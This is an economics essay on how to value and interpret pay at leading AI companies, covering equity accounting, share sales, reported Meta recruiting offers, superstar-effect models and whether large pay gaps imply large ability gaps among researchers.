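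Under US accounting rules, a company whose equity awards are delivered only after a listing generally records no cost for them until it lists, then records the cost of all the service to date at once. Anthropic's third quarter ended seven weeks before its listing. If some of its RSUs had this condition, the $1.7 billion excludes their cost, and its staff costs for the fourth quarter will include several years' worth of it. An analyst comparing the two quarters could then mistake the increase for a surge in hiring or pay.

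Tax-based earnings data mostly use the later value. An employee generally owes income tax on RSUs when the shares arrive, and on the most common type of option when using it to buy a share. If the company delivered the first year's shares at vesting, tax records would show the engineer earning $5.3 million from them. If delivery had to wait for the listing, the records would show nothing from the award until November, and then a larger amount. Any later rise in the share price counts as an investment gain and does not appear in wages.

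News reports value equity in several ways, often without saying which they used. The Wall Street Journal's average of $1.5 million a year in stock per OpenAI employee appears to be an accounting cost. For about 4,000 employees, it implies a total of around $6 billion a year, which is plausible given that OpenAI spent nearly $17 billion in 2025 on everything except payments to Microsoft.

Compton, by contrast, cites reports that Anthropic's employees held a combined $232 billion of equity when the company listed, or about $44 million each. The $232 billion is the market value of all the equity staff had accumulated and not yet sold, so it does not measure annual pay. It equals 34 years of staff costs at the third-quarter rate. The average also covers both early employees and recent recruits, whose holdings differ greatly.

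### Sales before a listing

Employees of a private company can sometimes sell shares in a tender offer, an organized sale at a set price. The buyers may be outside investors or, in a buyback, the company itself. Wilson cites an estimate by the technology news site The Information that OpenAI held at least eight share sales in the five years to June 2026, which brought its employees more than $9 billion.

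The largest employee share sales are recent. According to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (2026), OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 at a valuation of $500 billion. In August 2026, OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion.

An outside buyer's price is better evidence of what shares are worth than the company's own price, because outsiders risk their own money. In the August buyback, OpenAI was the only buyer and reused the valuation from its March funding round. Sellers received that price, but it does not show that investors would still have paid as much five months after the round.

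The amounts sold are a poor measure of annual pay. Dividing $7 billion by 4,000 employees gives $1.75 million each, which is close to the Journal's $1.5 million only by coincidence. Some sellers had already left the company, and the shares could come from several years of work. The total also excludes employees who kept all their shares, even if they earned more than those who sold.

Many Anthropic employees seem to have kept shares they could have sold. In a sale in early 2026, investors were reportedly willing to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of employees' shares, but employees sold less. One possible reason, according to 金融界, is that some expected a better price after the listing. If so, they were right, since Wilson puts the valuation before the sale at $350 billion, less than a quarter of the valuation at listing.

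This counts against applying a standard discount to shares that employees can't sell freely. People who choose to work at an AI company are probably more optimistic about it than the average investor. That optimism can outweigh the risk of having most of their wealth in one company, so they may be less eager to sell than the calculation above suggests. Tax or plans to give shares to charity may also affect the decision. Two colleagues with identical awards could end 2026 with very different realized pay because one sold in the spring and the other waited.

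### Equal work, unequal pay

The date of joining can matter even more than the date of sale. Suppose Anthropic hired four equally productive engineers at different times and gave each $1 million of shares a year, priced at the company's valuation when they joined. The table shows what one year's shares were worth once the company was valued at $965 billion, again before dilution.

| Latest valuation when the engineer joined | Value at grant | Value at $965 billion |
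|---|---|---|
| $58 billion (May 2025) | $1 million | $16.6 million |
| $183 billion (September 2025) | $1 million | $5.3 million |
| $350 billion (early 2026) | $1 million | $2.8 million |
| $965 billion (summer 2026) | $1 million | $1 million |

Little more than a year separates the first engineer from the last. A study that weighted these engineers by the current value of their shares would count one as nearly 17 times as productive as another who does the same job equally well.

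Part of the gap could reflect real differences between earlier and later hires. Earlier hires have more experience with the company's systems, and they accepted shares that might have become worthless. But an extra year of experience is unlikely to make an engineer 17 times as productive, and a reward for taking risk doesn't measure research output.

The error also distorts measured growth in effective labor. If a company has 100 engineers who all joined at the $58 billion valuation and hires another 100, equally good, at $965 billion, its effective labor doubles. But weighting each engineer by the current value of their shares, with each new hire counted as 1, raises the total only from 1,660 to 1,760, or 6 percent. The faster a company's share price rises, the more this method understates the contribution of new staff.

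The problem remains even when everyone joined on the same day. Suppose engineers receive $0.3 million in cash and $0.2 million in shares a year, while research scientists receive $0.5 million in cash and $1.5 million in shares. A scientist's total pay is 4 times an engineer's. If the shares become 5.3 times as valuable, the ratio rises to 6.2, because scientists receive a larger fraction of their pay in shares. The apparent gap in quality widens even though nobody's work has changed.

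### Which value suits a quality adjustment

The grant-date value of recent awards, spread over their vesting period and added to cash pay, is the best of these values for measuring quality. It is the closest to a competitive price because rival employers can still bid for the candidate on the day of an offer. A later rise in the share price depends on the whole company's prospects and investors' mood, so it is almost no help in judging which of two employees is better.

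The awards should be recent because old ones reflect old conditions in the job market. An analyst could assign everyone at a given job level the typical package that the company offers at that level this year, regardless of when they joined. The four engineers would then have equal weights. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a similar method when it weights groups of workers by their typical wage.

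If the engineer left just before the first part vested, Anthropic would keep shares worth $5.3 million. That amount mostly reflects the cost of keeping a promise made when the shares were cheap. Continuing to employ the engineer might suggest that Anthropic expects at least as much in return, which would support using the value at vesting, but a company that dismissed people to recover their shares would struggle to recruit anyone else. Vesting value would be the better choice for a study of what employees cost shareholders, or of why they stay.

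Grant-date values have weaknesses too:

- **Expected growth.** A candidate who expects the shares to triple may accept a smaller award than one who expects them to stand still. Two companies can then report different pay for people of the same ability.
- **Appraised prices.** Private companies often value employees' ordinary shares below the price investors pay for shares with extra rights. Accounts may therefore show a smaller award than the one a recruiter described to the candidate.
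- **Replacement awards.** An engineer who would forfeit $5.3 million of unvested shares by leaving may ask a new employer to make up the loss. The new award then partly reflects the old employer's share price, even at grant.

The main obstacle is that none of the accounts described here break down new awards by job level. Salary sites sometimes do, if contributors enter the original value of a recent offer, but entries that give the current value of old shares are again distorted by changes in the share price since the award. An analyst would need to know the date of each award and the share price used to value it before using such entries.

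## What do the reported nine- and ten-figure offers tell us?

News reports sometimes give the size of a named researcher's new pay package, which company accounts leave out. Most of the famous figures date from 2025, when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was recruiting for a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Many of these figures are the maximum value of an offer, and most come from anonymous sources, which makes them less reliable as evidence that companies consider one researcher worth hundreds of others.

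### The $1.5 billion offer

Andrew Tulloch worked at Meta for 11 years, then moved to OpenAI in 2023, where he helped train several models. He later co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg tried to buy the start-up. After Murati refused, Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees, according to *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* (Jin and Hagey, 2025). Unnamed sources said in the article that he offered Tulloch a billion-dollar package that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years with top bonuses and extraordinary share performance. A Meta spokesman called this description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said that any package depended on the share price rising.

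Tulloch declined, but he joined Meta in October 2025, and Thinking Machines confirmed his departure. The terms of his agreement with Meta are not public, according to NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed*. About eleven months later, Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch was leaving and had stayed only until Meta launched its AI assistant, Muse. He told colleagues he was leaving the day after the launch, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). The Wall Street Journal says he is joining Anthropic, but neither company has confirmed it, according to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta's star AI recruit, is leaving*.

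So the $1.5 billion is the highest possible value of an offer that Tulloch refused. The contract he later signed may have been larger or smaller, and the amount he received depends on how much of it had come due when he left. Suppose he had accepted the original offer at its billion-dollar value, entirely in shares that vested quarterly over six years. After eleven months he would have completed three of 24 quarters and earned $125 million. If the first shares vested only after a full year, he would have earned nothing for the same eleven months of work.

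### From a headline to a yearly figure

To compare the offer with ordinary pay, we need to convert the offer to a yearly figure and choose a baseline. One possible baseline is the sum of average stock pay and median base salary at OpenAI, about $1.8 million. Another is the median for research scientists at Meta, about $400,000 (Fortune, 2025).

| Version of the offer, over six years | Per year | Multiple of $1.8 million | Multiple of $0.4 million |
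|---|---|---|---|
| All bonuses and extraordinary share performance | $250 million | 139 | 625 |
| The billion-dollar value | $167 million | 93 | 417 |
| Only a tenth of the billion pays out | $17 million | 9 | 42 |

The last row is hypothetical because the reports do not give the guaranteed share of the offer. The multiples in the table range from 9 to 625. The reported term was "at least" six years, and if it was eight, every multiple would fall by a quarter.

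The value of stock compensation can depend on a large rise in the share price. In March 2026 Meta disclosed stock options for five senior executives, with exercise prices starting at $1,116. Its shares traded at about $671 the following month, according to Fortune (2026), so they would have had to rise by about 66% before any of the options were worth exercising. Tulloch's offer may have worked differently, but Meta's statement about a rising share price suggests that part of it could also have become worthless.

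The best figure for a quality adjustment would be the amount Meta expected to pay, with each outcome weighted by its probability. That amount is probably well below the figure in the top row, but outsiders can't calculate it without knowing the terms of the offers.

### Other cases from 2025

Ruoming Pang led a team of about 100 people who built Apple's language models. Bloomberg first reported that Meta had hired him for tens of millions of dollars a year, and two days later that the package exceeded $200 million over several years. Bloomberg again relied on unnamed sources. Its second story, carried by The Japan Times, also reported that Apple did not try to match the offer. Meta confirmed the hire, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million*, but apparently not the amount. The yearly figure is a guess because the number of years is unknown.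 A $200 million package would be about $67 million a year over three years, or $40 million a year over five.

Most of Pang's package was in shares, and much of it depended on performance targets and length of service. Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he left for OpenAI after seven months. He therefore probably received only a fraction of the $200 million.

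The reported terms for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher Meta recruited, were $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). That averages $62.5 million a year, but if Deitke received the full $100 million in the first year, the other three would average $50 million. Meta declined to comment on its recruits' pay.

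OpenAI responded to its rivals' offers by paying its own staff more. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a "special one-time award" for about 1,000 researchers and engineers, roughly a third of the company. There is little doubt that the award existed, because The Verge obtained Altman's message, which Digitpatrox's *OpenAI gives some employees a ‘special’ multimillion-dollar bonus* reproduces in part. The amounts are less certain, since they come from unnamed sources and OpenAI declined to comment. *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the most sought-after researchers would get mid-single-digit millions of dollars, and engineers hundreds of thousands on average. OpenAI would pay in quarterly installments over two years, in cash, stock or both, so a $5 million award would add $2.5 million a year. *Big AI Lures Talent With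 Huge Pay* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's retention bonuses went as high as $1.5 million. That is much less, but it may refer to different awards.

Altman justified the award by citing "movement in the market". The recipients were the same people doing the same jobs as the week before, so the award raised the price of their labor without changing its quality.

Companies can also acquire staff by buying part of the firm that employs them. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work. Calcalist describes recruiting Wang as the deal's main purpose. The deal was public, so its price is better established than any of the pay packages, but Calcalist's account of the motive is an outside interpretation. The price also doesn't show what Meta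 paid Wang himself or how long he agreed to stay.

Dividing $14.3 billion by the number of people who moved would greatly overstate their pay, because Meta kept the stake in Scale AI. If the stake was worth $10 billion as an investment, Meta paid $4.3 billion for the staff and any other benefits of the deal. If it was worth $14 billion, Meta paid $0.3 billion. An analyst would therefore have to value Scale AI before estimating the value of its people.

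### What else the money can buy

A company that hires a researcher from a rival gains knowledge of the rival's work as well as the person's research skill. Someone who has trained a leading model knows which unpublished experiments failed, and can save a new employer from repeating them. Few people have this experience, and TNW notes that they take it with them when they change laboratories. For example, Meta offered no competitive reasoning model to the public when it hired Trapit Bansal, who had helped create OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. Bansal's knowledge of how to build one could be worth a great deal to Meta. But OpenAI already had that knowledge, so a payment for it does not measure new discoveries. The hire may still speed up the field by giving a second company a better starting point.

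Some packages pay for leadership. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that the company was filling a few leadership roles and that "those people do command a premium", according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. If a leader makes a team of 100 people 10 percent more productive, this adds as much effective labor as ten extra team members. The size of this contribution depends on the team. The same person would add much less working alone, and a second leader of the same team might add almost nothing.

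Recruits may also bring colleagues. Sherwood News' *Two more top OpenAI researchers defect to Meta* reports that Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked closely together at OpenAI, both left for Meta. More than 20 OpenAI employees followed Murati to Thinking Machines. Five of that company's founding members moved to Meta in spring 2026, some months after Tulloch, though TNW does not say he persuaded them. If Meta pays one person extra in the hope that five others will follow, a pay-weighted measure of all six people will count part of the followers' work twice.

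A famous recruit can also make a laboratory more attractive to other candidates. Meta had reason to want this, because Calcalist describes the debut of its Llama 4 model as underwhelming. Hiring a researcher also makes her unavailable to the rest of the industry, as an opinion article in The Independent observes. Suppose a researcher's own work would add $30 million a year to Meta's profits, and weakening a competitor would add another $20 million. Meta could then pay her up to $50 million a year, even if she would have done equally good research for the competitor. The extra $20 million is part of her value to Meta but doesn't reflect any gain to AI research as a whole.

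### Why the reported cases are a biased sample

Ordinary pay packages don't make the news. Erik Meijer, a former senior director of engineering at Meta, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies watch each other's compensation, "so on average it is very close". According to Jin and Hagey, Meta contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees in 2025 and hired at least ten, but pay figures are public for only a few of Meta's recruits.

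An invented example shows how large the bias could be. A laboratory hires 50 researchers, three at $50 million a year and 47 at $3 million. If reporters learn only about the three, average pay appears to be $50 million. The true average is $5.8 million, and the median is $3 million.

The reported amounts are also likely to be too high, partly because reporters often give the maximum value of a package. Some figures come from competitors, such as Altman's claim that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Several reports then suggested that Lucas Beyer and two colleagues from OpenAI's Zurich office had received such bonuses, but Beyer called this "fake news". *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* reports that Bosworth told Meta employees the offers were not signing bonuses but combined several kinds of pay, and implied that only a few very senior people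 might have been offered that much.

Altman had an interest in making the offers sound enormous, since he also boasted that nobody important had accepted one. Fortune (2025) reports that departures began within days. Meta's denials aren't neutral either, because it has to keep thousands of employees content with much lower pay, and it gave no alternative figures.

Refusals create a different bias, because someone who turns down a large offer appears in pay data at their current salary even though a rival was willing to pay more. According to Jin and Hagey, OpenAI researchers who rejected Meta believed that OpenAI was closer to building human-level AI, preferred a smaller company, or did not want their work to serve a product that relied on advertising. Meta had even less success recruiting from Anthropic, where Jin and Hagey name only two recruits, both former Meta employees. Pay data will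 therefore tend to understate the value of people at companies whose staff care strongly about where they work.

Pay does matter to some of the same people. In 2016, when Tulloch was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook (now Meta), OpenAI was offering new recruits $300,000 including a bonus. He came close to accepting but worried about the pay cut, and joined only seven years later.

### What the departures can show

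Pang and Tulloch both left Meta within a year, and another recruit, Ethan Knight, left after a few weeks. These departures are good evidence that large packages do not guarantee people will stay, but only weak evidence that Meta overpaid for their work, since people who leave early may forfeit much of the reported amount.

OpenAI spent several months recruiting Pang before he left Meta, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires ex-Apple models head from Meta*. A second company evidently thought highly of him, which makes it less likely that Meta had misjudged his ability. But OpenAI may also have wanted his knowledge of Meta's systems, and it has not disclosed what it pays him.

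Meta's products don't reveal Tulloch's marginal product either, because nobody can observe what the company would have achieved without him. 凤凰网 describes the models Meta released in the months before he left as competitive, so the company seems to have recovered from Llama 4. But over the same period it also hired many other researchers, put Wang in charge, and planned capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026. Tulloch's decision to wait for Muse may mean that he was needed for the launch, or only that he wanted to see it finished.

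The press also covers departures more than good work by people who stay. A fairer test would follow everyone Meta hired in 2025, including those on ordinary pay packages, and compare them with similar researchers who stayed with their previous employers.

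## Does a hundredfold pay gap mean a hundredfold gap in ability?

Economic theory gives little support for the idea that a researcher who earns a hundred times as much as another has a hundred times the ability. "Ability" here means how much someone would achieve in a given job with given resources. Competition can push pay toward the value a person adds, but that value also depends on the resources she actually has and on who else could do the job. A small advantage in ability can therefore earn a very large premium. In other circumstances, people who get far more done than their colleagues earn only slightly more.

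Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates yearly pay at around $50,000 for postdoctoral researchers and more than $30 million for the best-paid researchers at leading AI companies, a ratio of about 600. Even within those companies, the best-paid researchers earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. These estimates are rough, and the $30 million figure comes from news reports.

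### The superstar effect

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen described how a market can turn small differences in ability into large differences in pay. This superstar effect requires that one person's work reach a large market and that more work of lower quality be a poor substitute for better work.

If 10 million listeners would each pay $1 more for the better of two singers' albums, her album can earn $10 million more, even though each listener finds it only slightly better. A plumber with the same edge over a rival can serve only one customer at a time, so the edge is worth a few dollars a job. Epoch AI finds this pattern in US earnings data, where an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, but a truck driver at the 90th percentile earns only 1.4 times as much as the median truck driver.

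If two worse albums gave listeners as much enjoyment as one better album, record companies would hire two cheaper singers and the better singer's premium would disappear. Sprinting is an extreme case where several weaker performers can't replace a stronger one. Usain Bolt won the 100 meters at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, little more than 1 percent of his time, and no team of slower runners could have taken his place. Autor (2026) applies the point to jobs in general in the lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities*. When a job needs exactly one person, and output depends on the job as well as the person, wages are not necessarily proportional to skill.

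The premium also depends on how many superstars there are. Epoch AI cites a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers search independently through the same pool of ideas. Each additional researcher of the same quality mostly finds what the others have already found, so the value of each addition falls exponentially. A researcher's pay could therefore drop when several equally good people enter the field, even if her own work is as good as before.

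### How the model works for chief executives

Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, calculated how strong the effect could be for chief executives. In their model, every company has one chief executive, and a better one raises the company's value by a slightly higher percentage. The same percentage is worth more dollars at a larger company, so larger companies outbid smaller ones. The best executive ends up at the largest company, the second best at the second largest, and so on.

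Let n be the rank of a company and its executive, with 1 at the top. S(n) is the company's value, T(n) the executive's talent, w(n) the executive's pay, and C a constant that converts talent into a percentage gain. A company that considers hiring someone slightly higher in the ranking compares the extra pay with the extra value. When no company wants to switch, the two are equal:

w′(n) = C × S(n) × T′(n)

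The prime marks the rate of change with rank. To solve the equation, Gabaix and Landier need to know how company size and talent vary near the top. Company values are roughly in inverse proportion to rank, so S(n) = A/n, and the tenth-largest company is worth a tenth as much as the largest. Nobody can observe talent directly, but a result from the statistics of extreme values helps. For nearly all common distributions, the gaps between neighbors near the top follow T′(n) = −B × n^(β−1). Gabaix and Landier set β at about 2/3, which reproduces the observed relationship between pay and company size. Substituting both expressions gives

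w′(n) = −ABC × n^(−4/3)

and therefore, ignoring the comparatively tiny pay of the lowest-ranked executive,

w(n) = 3ABC × n^(−1/3)

The cube root of 250 is 6.3, so the top executive earns 6.3 times as much as the 250th.

The talent gap behind this ratio is minute. In 2004 the 250th company was worth about $25 billion, and the executive at that rank earned about $8.3 million. If that company could have employed the top executive for a year at no extra cost, its value would have risen by

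½ × (1 − 250^(−2/3)) × $8.34 million ÷ $25 billion = 0.016 percent

This is about $4 million, although in the model the top executive earns $44 million more than the 250th. The pay gap is much larger than the gain because the top executive works at a far bigger company, where the same advantage is worth more. If the executive's influence lasted only one year instead of permanently, the gain would still be small, at roughly a quarter of 1 percent of that year's earnings.

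A simpler argument supports the same conclusion without formulas. If a $25 billion company declines to pay an extra $25 million for a better executive, it must expect that person to add less than 0.1 percent to its value. A larger company that does pay the extra must expect to gain at least $25 million. In a competitive market, the pay gap therefore lies between what the better executive would add at the smaller company and what the same person adds at the larger one.

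Apple did not try to match Meta's offer to Ruoming Pang, which suggests that it expected losing him to cost less than the extra pay. However, Apple may also have worried that matching the offer would lead the rest of his team to demand raises.

### How well the model fits

The model predicts that if every company doubles in value, every chief executive's pay will double too, even though nobody has become more talented. Gabaix and Landier found that the value of large US companies rose sixfold between 1980 and 2003, and so did their chief executives' pay. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat tested the theory on later years. Company values fell by 17 percent from 2007 to 2009, and pay fell by 28 percent. From 2009 to 2011, values rose by 19 percent and pay by 22 percent.

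Earlier history fits less well. US executives' pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, and in Japan executives' pay did not keep up with the large rise in company values in the 1980s. Gabaix and Landier suggest that companies in both cases may have promoted their own managers instead of competing for outsiders. Other economists attribute high executive pay partly to weak boards that let managers take more than they are worth.

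AI companies compete intensely for outside hires, so this part of the model fits them. If it holds, a rise in top researchers' pay may reflect only that their employers have more money at stake.

If AI researchers' pay fell with rank as chief executives' does, in proportion to n^(−1/3) for the person ranked n, the first person would earn ten times as much as the thousandth. That is close to the gap that Epoch AI describes within leading companies. A hundredfold gap would appear only between the first person and the millionth, and these companies employ only thousands of people. For the superstar effect to explain a hundredfold gap among AI researchers, talent or resources would have to be more unequal at the top than they are for chief executives.

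### From company value to compute budgets

Compute is the main resource that magnifies an AI researcher's ability. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on compute for research, and one researcher's choices make that compute yield 1 percent more useful results. If the company values the results at what the compute cost, she is worth $100 million a year more than someone who leaves the yield unchanged. A budget of that size is realistic, since OpenAI's research payments to Microsoft in 2025, probably for compute, were about as large. With a $1 billion budget, the same researcher would be worth only $10 million a year more.

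Suppose a researcher would get 1% more results from the same compute than the next-best candidate, and those extra results are worth $100 million to the company. If the next-best candidate earns $1 million, the company could pay the researcher up to $101 million, or 101 times as much.

This calculation assumes that one person influences the whole budget. If ten people each direct a tenth of it, a 1 percent improvement is worth only $10 million per person. The calculation also gives only the maximum premium. A rival with a $5 billion budget would gain $50 million from hiring her and would bid no more than that, so her premium could be anywhere from $50 million to $100 million.

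The $1.5 billion offer to Andrew Tulloch was reportedly worth at most $250 million a year, or 0.2 percent of the roughly $125 billion that Meta planned to invest in 2026. Much of that investment was for running products, not for research. If a tenth of it went to research, Tulloch would have had to raise the yield of that research spending by 2 percent to justify the offer. Meta could therefore have made the offer without believing that he could do the work of hundreds of ordinary scientists.

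Gabaix and Landier's equations can also produce a hundredfold gap if talent follows a bell curve. In that case β is about 0, and pay is roughly in inverse proportion to rank. To take invented figures, let the top researcher earn $100 million and direct $10 billion of compute, while the hundredth earns $1 million and directs $100 million. Repeating the earlier steps with β = 0, the top researcher would raise the yield of the hundredth's budget by

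ln(100) × $1 million ÷ $100 million = 4.6 percent

A hundredfold pay gap would then correspond to a difference in results of less than 5 percent. This figure depends on the invented budgets, so it is not an estimate of the true gap, but it shows that competition can sustain a hundredfold pay gap without a large gap in ability.

### When extra researchers find the same things

Epoch AI argues that AI research meets both of Rosen's conditions. ChatGPT's almost one billion users all rely on a handful of models, so one improvement can reach everyone at once. More researchers are a poor substitute for better ones because compute limits how many experiments a company can run. The scarce skill is research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running.

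Epoch AI imagines a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them, and a very good researcher gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they all arrive at the same two insights.

The superstar in this example is only 1.5 times as good as the very good researcher, but the value of adding each to a team can differ far more. If the team already has a very good researcher, another one adds nothing, while a superstar adds a third insight. Pay based on these contributions would make the superstar look vastly better. It would be a good guide to whom to hire next, but would exaggerate the difference in how much each could do alone.

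The example depends on how much the very good researchers' insights overlap. If two of them have one insight in common and one each of their own, they find three in total, as many as the superstar. If their successes are unrelated, they find 3.6 on average, more than the superstar. People with different training and interests probably overlap less than Epoch AI assumes, which would weaken the superstar effect. But coordinating more people takes time, so companies in a hurry may prefer one person with better judgment.

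The race between AI companies raises the stakes further. Epoch AI suggests they may be competing for a prize worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, the value of automating much of human labor. If the prize is $10 trillion, a researcher who raises a company's chance of winning by a thousandth of a percentage point is worth $100 million to it. But raising one company's chance lowers its rivals' chances, so much of the spending on such hires could cancel out. Epoch AI compares this with high-frequency traders, who pay huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society.

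Epoch AI does not measure how much better the superstars are. It notes that existing tests, such as METR's RE-Bench, consist of small, separate tasks, while real projects involve millions of lines of code and many people. Its essay makes a good case that small differences in ability could produce the observed pay, but it does not rule out large ones.

This uncertainty affects forecasts of how much AI systems could speed up research. Suppose a company could run many copies of a system that works exactly like a top human researcher. If a hundredfold pay gap reflects a hundredfold gap in ability, those copies would speed up research much more than copies of an average researcher. Epoch AI warns that the advantage may be far smaller if most of the pay gap comes from the superstar effect. In its ten-experiment example, a thousand identical copies of the superstar would still find the same three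 insights, and would need more compute or different ways of thinking to find others. But Epoch AI doubts that people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly in an "intelligence explosion" rely much on the assumption that top researchers are a hundred times better.

### How pay can understate ability

Employers do not always pay large premiums to their best people. Frank (1984), in *Interdependent Preferences and the Competitive Wage Structure*, offers one reason: if workers care how their income compares with their colleagues' and can choose whom they work with, pay within a company will vary less than productivity. The most productive workers accept less pay than the value they add in return for high rank, while the least productive are paid more than they add to make up for low rank.

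For example, suppose one engineer adds $3 million a year in value to a company and another adds $1 million. The first would give up at least $0.5 million in pay to be the senior of the two, and the second would accept the junior position for an extra $0.5 million or less. The company can then pay them $2.5 million and $1.5 million. Compared with paying each engineer the value they add, total payroll is the same and neither engineer is worse off, but the pay ratio is 1.7 when the productivity ratio is 3.

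An engineer at one company can earn more than an engineer who adds more value at another. For example, an engineer who adds $2.8 million may earn $3.2 million as the weakest member of an exceptional team, more than an engineer who adds $3 million and leads a weaker team. Frank demonstrates the effect with a theoretical example and does not estimate how strong it is among researchers.

Pay bands compress salaries too. Under the range in Anthropic's advert for software engineers, the highest base salary could be at most 1.27 times the lowest, however much the engineers differed in ability, though equity may widen the gap.

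In 1957, the physicist William Shockley noticed a much larger mismatch between pay and output in research laboratories. According to *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a blog post about his paper, the best researcher was likely to earn only 50 to 100 percent more than the average but produce about ten times as much. Shockley blamed rigid salary structures and concluded that managers should hire the most productive researchers even at double the usual pay. Each of their papers would then cost a fifth as much as an average researcher's.

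Shockley counted publications and patents, which vary in value and often depend on colleagues' work. AI companies have also largely abandoned the salary structures he criticized, at least for their top researchers. The best-paid researchers earn more than ten times as much as most colleagues, so their pay is clearly not capped at double the average. Pay compression is more likely among the ordinary engineers and scientists who are paid within standard bands.

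### Accepting less for preferred work

Researchers may also take lower pay for work they prefer. This is hard to detect by comparing different people, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom to do science. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, removed differences in ability by comparing job offers made to the same postdoctoral biologist. Jobs with more opportunity to do science offered lower wages, including when he looked only at jobs outside universities. The result depended on this comparison, which suggests that ordinary pay comparisons would miss the trade-off.

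Moving from Facebook to OpenAI at the pay OpenAI was offering in 2016 would have cut Tulloch's income by 63 percent, though his ability would not have changed. When researchers turn down higher offers, the best offer they reject is better evidence of their market value than the salary they accept.

However, some researchers who turn down larger offers don't expect to lose money by staying. A researcher might receive $1 million a year in cash and $1 million in shares. If she expects the shares to become five times as valuable, she values the package at $6 million and may reject $5 million from a rival purely for the money. To measure how much pay she gave up for her preferred work, an analyst would need to know what she expected the shares to be worth.

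Researchers' preferences among employers can also raise pay. If many researchers would rather work at OpenAI or Anthropic, Meta has to offer more to attract the same person. Weighting staff by pay would then overstate Meta's effective labor relative to its more popular rivals'. Stern's data on biologists are evidence that scientists accept lower pay for jobs they prefer, but they don't measure how much pay AI researchers will give up for a company's mission or culture.

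### Bargaining, promotion and mistakes

Even when an employer knows exactly what a researcher is worth, her pay depends on her alternatives. In the compute example, the $50 million between the most the rival would pay and the employer's own gain is open to negotiation. A colleague of equal ability who has no rival offer could earn much less.

Companies may also set the pay for a senior post high to motivate the people competing for it, as in a tournament. If ten researchers on $1 million each compete for one $5 million position, the prize can make all ten work harder. The winner may be only slightly better than the runner-up, or just luckier. Part of the extra $4 million buys effort from the nine who lose, so it isn't a measure of the winner's ability.

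Employers also misjudge people. In Gabaix and Landier's model, "talent" means the market's estimate of ability, based on imperfect evidence such as past performance. Sensible employers discount that evidence. If half of the variation in researchers' track records is luck, someone whose record is ten points above average is probably about five points better than average, and employers will pay for a five-point advantage. Actual ability therefore varies more than employers' estimates of it, and some people with identical pay will differ a great deal in ability.

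But bidding can push pay above what a researcher is worth. Say a researcher would be worth $60 million to any of three companies, which estimate the value at $30 million, $70 million and $80 million. The estimates are right on average, but the company with the highest estimate hires the researcher and has to pay just over $70 million to outbid the second. Companies can avoid this by bidding below their estimates, but they have little time to be careful in a race.

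One employer's high pay can raise pay across the market. In Gabaix and Landier's model, pay doubles for every chief executive if 10 percent of companies want to pay twice as much as others of their size, but falls by only 9 percent if 10 percent want to pay half as much. Raises affect the market more than cuts because pay rises only with the cube root of company size, so a company that wants to pay double has to bid as if it were about eleven times as large. OpenAI's special award to its staff in 2025 is consistent with Meta's offers having raised pay elsewhere in this way.

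### Which comparisons hold up

Some of these distortions change only the size of a pay gap, but others can leave the better person with lower pay.

| Cause | Effect on pay gaps | Does the abler person still earn more? |
|---|---|---|
| Superstar effect and racing | Widens them | Yes, among people competing for the same kind of job |
| A few generous employers | Raises pay everywhere | Yes, in Gabaix and Landier's model |
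| Concern for rank | Narrows them | Within a company, but not always between companies |
| Promotion contests | Widens them | Usually, unless luck decides the winner |
| Preferred work | Either | Not necessarily |
| Bargaining power | Either | Not necessarily |
| Employers' mistakes | Either | Only on average |

Ranking people by pay is therefore most reliable when they do similar work at the same company and received their offers at about the same time. Averages over many such people are more reliable still, because differences in bargaining and luck partly cancel out. Averaging does not remove a difference that affects a whole group, such as one company's greater appeal to researchers.

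Ability ratios are harder to infer from pay, even in a perfectly competitive market. Talent enters the equation for chief executives' pay only through T′(n), the change in talent from one rank to the next. Adding the same amount of talent to everyone would leave every pay gap unchanged but bring the ratios of their abilities closer to 1. To turn a pay gap into a ratio of abilities, an analyst also needs to know how much the lower-paid researcher contributes in total, which can't be determined from pay alone.

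Only some questions require the ratio of abilities. A company deciding whom to hire next should consider the value each candidate would add to its present team, including any superstar premium. A pay-weighted labor index uses the same kind of value, so it can work for small changes in staff if the company's gains also advance AI research. Forecasting what a thousand copies of a researcher could achieve requires knowing how much each copy can do and how much their work would overlap.

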